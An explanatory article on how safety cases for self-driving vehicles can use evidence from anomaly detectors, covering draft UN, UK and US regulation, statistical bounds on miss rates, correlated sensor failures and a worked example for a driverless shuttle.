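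Countries have six months from July 30, 2026 to object to UN Regulation No. 185, according to a formal notice from the United Nations (2026). Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

Both documents require a safety case, made up of claims, arguments and evidence, that an authority or assessor reviews. The car has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests. This lets manufacturers use evidence from an anomaly monitor, but each authority must judge how much evidence is enough.

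The drafting group also discussed a May 2026 proposal by an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures to count animals as road users. Other experts replied that the draft already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians, and some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The group agreed to discuss it further in July. An occupancy network trained on SemanticKITTI has no animal class, so its developers would need another way to show that the car responds to a dog.

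The United Kingdom has a law on self-driving vehicles but has not yet finalised the statement of safety principles needed to apply it. The government will use this statement to decide which vehicles to authorise (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). The draft includes a theme on hazard anticipation, perception and reaction, and the final version should go to Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

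The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in May 2026 (Inside Global Tech). In January, NHTSA asked for views on the draft global regulation, including its safety case requirement, in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The proposed SELF DRIVE Act would make manufacturers submit a safety case to NHTSA but let them certify it themselves, Smart Cities Dive reports. A House subcommittee passed it 12 to 11 in February. In June, Congress was considering similar rules for commercial vehicles in a separate transport bill, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

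China helped write the global regulation (People's Daily Online, *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems*, 2026), but the requirements will bind manufacturers there only if China adopts them in its own rules.

### How much a perfect test proves

A detector that finds every object in a test may still miss some on the road. If it misses a share p of all objects, the chance that it finds n independent ones without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

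(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. VAA-KITTI has 500 images with one object in each, so a detector that missed none of them would show only that its miss rate is probably below 3/500, or 0.6%. With one miss the bound rises to about 0.95%, and with five misses to 2.1%.

But the 500 images come from only three drives. If they are equivalent to 54 independent images, as in the earlier example, a perfect result would support only the claim that the miss rate is at most 5.4%.

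These figures are also far better than any detector has achieved. On STU's test drives, the strongest lidar method found about a quarter of the objects under a strict overlap rule.

### Kinds of object that nobody tested

The 3/n bound assumes that the test objects are a random sample of what the car will meet, but Zhang and colleagues chose the 26 categories of anomaly in VAA-KITTI. However large the test, a perfect score on cows and garbage bags is weak evidence that the system will detect a sheet of glass.

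A fleet's own records can show how large this gap is. Suppose test cars record 500 unknown objects on ordinary roads, and 40 of them are the only example of their kind. An estimate named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing puts the chance that the next object is of a new kind at

P(new kind) ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / n = 40/500 = 8%

The detector might miss every object of a new kind, in which case its overall miss rate could be as high as about 8.6%, even if it found all 500 objects. The true rate is probably lower, because a detector that works on every kind recorded so far should also work on many others. But that is a judgement about how well the detector generalises, and the 3/n formula does not support it.

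The estimate doesn't work on a test set like VAA-KITTI, because people chose how often each kind of object appears. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers divide objects into kinds. If "furniture" is one kind, a new type of chair doesn't count as new.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the writing of UL 4600, has argued since 2018 that rare surprises may limit safety. Suppose that rare objects make up 5% of all unknown objects a fleet encounters. If there are 50 equally common kinds of rare object, the fleet will almost certainly have seen them all after 10,000 encounters with unknown objects. If there are 10,000 equally common kinds, it will have seen only about 5% of them. Even if engineers fixed the detector for every kind the fleet had seen, about 95% of the kinds would remain.

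### From missed objects to injuries

How low the miss rate must be depends on how often the car meets unknown objects and what happens when it fails to respond. The injury rate is

injuries per hour = λ · m · c

where λ is the number of unknown objects in the car's path per hour, m is the chance that the vehicle fails to respond in time, and c is the chance that such a failure injures someone.

Suppose an object appears once every 10 hours, one failure in 10 causes an injury, and the company accepts one such injury per million hours. Then the failure rate per object, m, can't exceed 0.01%. Showing this directly would require the vehicle to avoid 30,000 independent objects without a failure, which would take 300,000 hours on ordinary roads. Testing with objects placed on a closed road is much faster, but engineers choose those objects, so they may not represent what the vehicle would encounter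 on ordinary roads.

All three inputs are uncertain, and the exposure rate λ can vary greatly with the route. A motorway with many lorries probably has more lost cargo than a campus road. If the company moves the car to a road with five times as many objects, the injury rate rises fivefold even though the detector is the same.

Adding a second sensor seems to reduce the amount of test data needed. If a camera system and a lidar system each miss 1% of objects independently, both miss the same object 0.01% of the time. Each system then needs a perfect result on only 300 objects instead of 30,000. In a 2017 paper on safe self-driving cars, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, used this kind of argument to reduce the data needed for validation.

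However, it is a strong assumption that the two systems miss objects independently. Suppose 2% of unknown objects are low and dark. Each system misses half of these but only 0.5% of other objects, so each has a total miss rate of about 1.5%. If the misses were independent, both systems would miss the same object 0.02% of the time. The real share is 0.5%, more than 20 times as high, and almost all of it comes from the low, dark objects.

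Even software written by separate teams tends to fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written independently to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. Several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Camera and lidar systems can share sources of error other than difficult objects. Heavy rain affects both, and a calibration error can misalign their data. If a single network combines the data, one mistake in that network can make the data from both sensors useless.

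OccOoD and EchoOOD can't flag an object that the network they monitor marks as empty. The network's miss causes the detector's miss, so a safety case can't treat the two as independent and multiply their rates. A separate check of raw lidar returns would be more useful here than a better anomaly score.

Engineers can measure shared failures by testing the lidar system on objects that the camera system misses. If the lidar system finds all 300 objects in a sample of 300, its miss rate on such objects is probably below 1%. But the sample has to represent everything the camera system misses, not just the failures that are easiest to reproduce.

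### A sample argument for an anomaly monitor

The table outlines a safety argument for a hypothetical driverless shuttle with a camera-based occupancy network, an anomaly monitor and lidar. The numbers are examples, not recommended limits.

| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The shuttle hits an unknown object because the planner relies on a wrong label |
| Operating conditions | One fixed 5 km route, at most 30 km/h, in daylight and without heavy rain or snow |
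| Claim | If an unknown object is at least 30 cm high and the network marks it as occupied, the monitor flags it at least 15 m ahead in at least 95% of cases |
| Evidence for detection | Tests with 208 different objects and no more than five misses |
| Evidence on false alarms | 300 hours of ordinary driving without a needless emergency stop |
| Counter-evidence | Every missed object, every kind of object left out of the tests, and published failures of similar detectors |
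| Monitoring after release | Staff review all contacts and near misses with objects, and a sample of ordinary drives |
| Limit for suspending service | Ten misses among the first 100 unknown objects |

The safety case depends heavily on the operating conditions. At 30 km/h the shuttle needs about 12 m to stop, including the time to confirm an object in three frames, so detection at 15 m leaves a small margin. At 50 km/h it would need 27 m, so the same evidence would not support the safety case.

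The 95% claim is based on the number of objects tested and the number missed. If the true recall were 95%, a test with 208 independent objects would produce five or fewer misses just under 5% of the time. With no misses, 59 objects would be enough to support the same claim. The team has to choose the number of objects before testing, because adding more until the result looks good would invalidate the calculation.

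By design, the claim excludes objects that the network marks as empty space. The safety case needs a separate claim for these, supported by tests of the lidar check, because the monitor could meet its 95% target even if the shuttle hit every object the network missed.

The argument should include counter-evidence so that a reviewer can see what could make the claim false. Published work contains plenty of it for a monitor based on ProOOD. The method scores much lower on real anomalies than on painted ones, and Zhang and colleagues warn that its failure to detect small or distant objects may pose risks in safety-critical settings. They write that "further optimization is required before real-world deployment", citing its dependence on depth estimates and its limits in diverse environments. Their test results don't include the share of objects found at 15 m, so even higher scores would not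 support the claim in the table.

The limit for suspending service, ten or more misses in 100 unknown objects, can also lead to the wrong decision. If the monitor misses 5% of objects, as the claim allows, there is about a 3% chance of an unnecessary suspension. If the miss rate has doubled to 10%, the chance of a suspension is only 55%. At one unknown object every 10 hours, encountering 100 of them takes 1,000 hours of driving. A stricter limit would lead to earlier suspension when the miss rate rises, but also to more unnecessary suspensions.

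Someone also has to find the anomalies the monitor misses, since it can't report them. Lidar logs, passenger reports and human review of randomly chosen drives could help. The data that EU law requires would not be enough, because the European Commission's 2022 list of events to record includes collisions and the start of emergency manoeuvres but not anomaly alarms. If the shuttle slowed gently for a box, the required record might not include the event.

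### SMIRK and later safety cases

*Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (Markus Borg and colleagues, 2022) presents one of the few complete public safety cases for a system with an OOD detector. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object ahead, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. The OOD detector is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild familiar images. If it rebuilds an image badly, the image is probably unlike the training data.

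Unlike the shuttle, SMIRK does not brake when its OOD detector rejects an image. Borg and colleagues were particularly concerned that needless braking could cause a rear-end collision, and a human driver was still responsible for stopping. In a driverless car, the same response would mean not braking for the objects the car was least able to recognize. The safety argument for an OOD detector therefore can't be copied from one vehicle to another, even if the detector is identical.

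The argument follows AMLAS, a method that Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York developed for safety cases for machine learning components. Engineers start from the hazards of the whole system, derive requirements for the component, and collect evidence from its data, training and tests. SMIRK's evidence covers a very narrow set of simulated driving conditions. The unfamiliar objects included simple geometric shapes, which are probably much easier to tell from pedestrians than a shop mannequin would be.

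More recent safety cases cover real vehicles, but less of them is public. Waymo described its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Francesca Favarò and colleagues. The truck company Aurora, which began driverless runs in Texas in 2025, has published the structure of its safety case. Its five main claims are that the truck is proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. An outsider can check such a structure for missing hazards but can't check the test results behind it. SMIRK is the better model for an argument about an OOD detector, while Waymo's and Aurora's documents are better guides to everything else a driverless service has to prove.

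### Can a monitor carry safety credit?

Safety engineers disagree about how much a good monitor should count towards a vehicle's safety. The case for giving it credit is mainly practical, because a team can test a monitor on thousands of objects, learn why it fails and repeat the tests after every software update. AMLAS and SMIRK show how to connect such results to a hazard.

Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that safety is a property of a whole system, and that accidents can happen even if every component meets its specification. The Uber crash in Tempe supports her argument, since the sensors detected the pedestrian but other parts of the system did not use that detection to prevent the collision.

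*Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin et al., 2023) argues that monitors should be tested on whether they catch wrong predictions, rather than on whether they detect unfamiliar inputs. In its experiments with images, good OOD scores could give a false impression of safety, and the monitor with the best OOD score was not always the best at catching errors. By this standard, a monitor for an occupancy network should not score higher for flagging an unfamiliar box that the car would have avoided anyway.

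Evidence from whole vehicles avoids these problems but takes an enormous amount of driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the same 3/n rule to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as US drivers. Waymo's 2025 comparison with human drivers, by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles, which was enough to find lower rates of several kinds of injury crash because these are much more common than deaths.

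Crashes involving unknown objects are rare as well. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety linked road debris to more than 200,000 police-reported crashes in the United States from 2011 to 2014. Americans drove about 12 trillion miles in those years, so there was roughly one such crash per 60 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 180 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher than the national one. The comparison is rough because the national figure includes motorways and cargo that falls directly onto other vehicles. Even so, a fleet could have an excellent overall record and still provide little evidence about debris.

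Under the UN and EU rules, authorities approve the driving system as a whole, but manufacturers can submit several kinds of evidence. A monitor's test results can therefore be part of the safety case, as long as the manufacturer shows how the monitor reduces the risk of the whole vehicle.

Engineers could measure this reduction by running tests with the monitor off and on. Suppose they replay or stage 100 encounters with unknown objects. With the monitor off, the network marks 10 objects as empty, and the car fails in those encounters. The planner avoids 85 of the other 90 because it treats every occupied voxel as an obstacle, but it responds badly to five because a wrong label makes it mispredict their motion. With the monitor on, the car handles three of those five correctly but still fails on the 10 marked empty. Failures fall from 15 to 12, so the safety case should credit the monitor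 with a 20% reduction, even if it flagged 90% of the objects that the network marked as occupied.

The experiment needs fewer objects than a direct proof of safety. If the monitor made no difference, each change in outcome would be as likely to be for the worse as for the better, and the probability that five changes would all be for the better would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. At three changes per 100 objects, the engineers would need about 170 objects to see five changes. They would also have to compare false braking on ordinary drives, because a monitor that prevents collisions with boxes could cause rear-end collisions.
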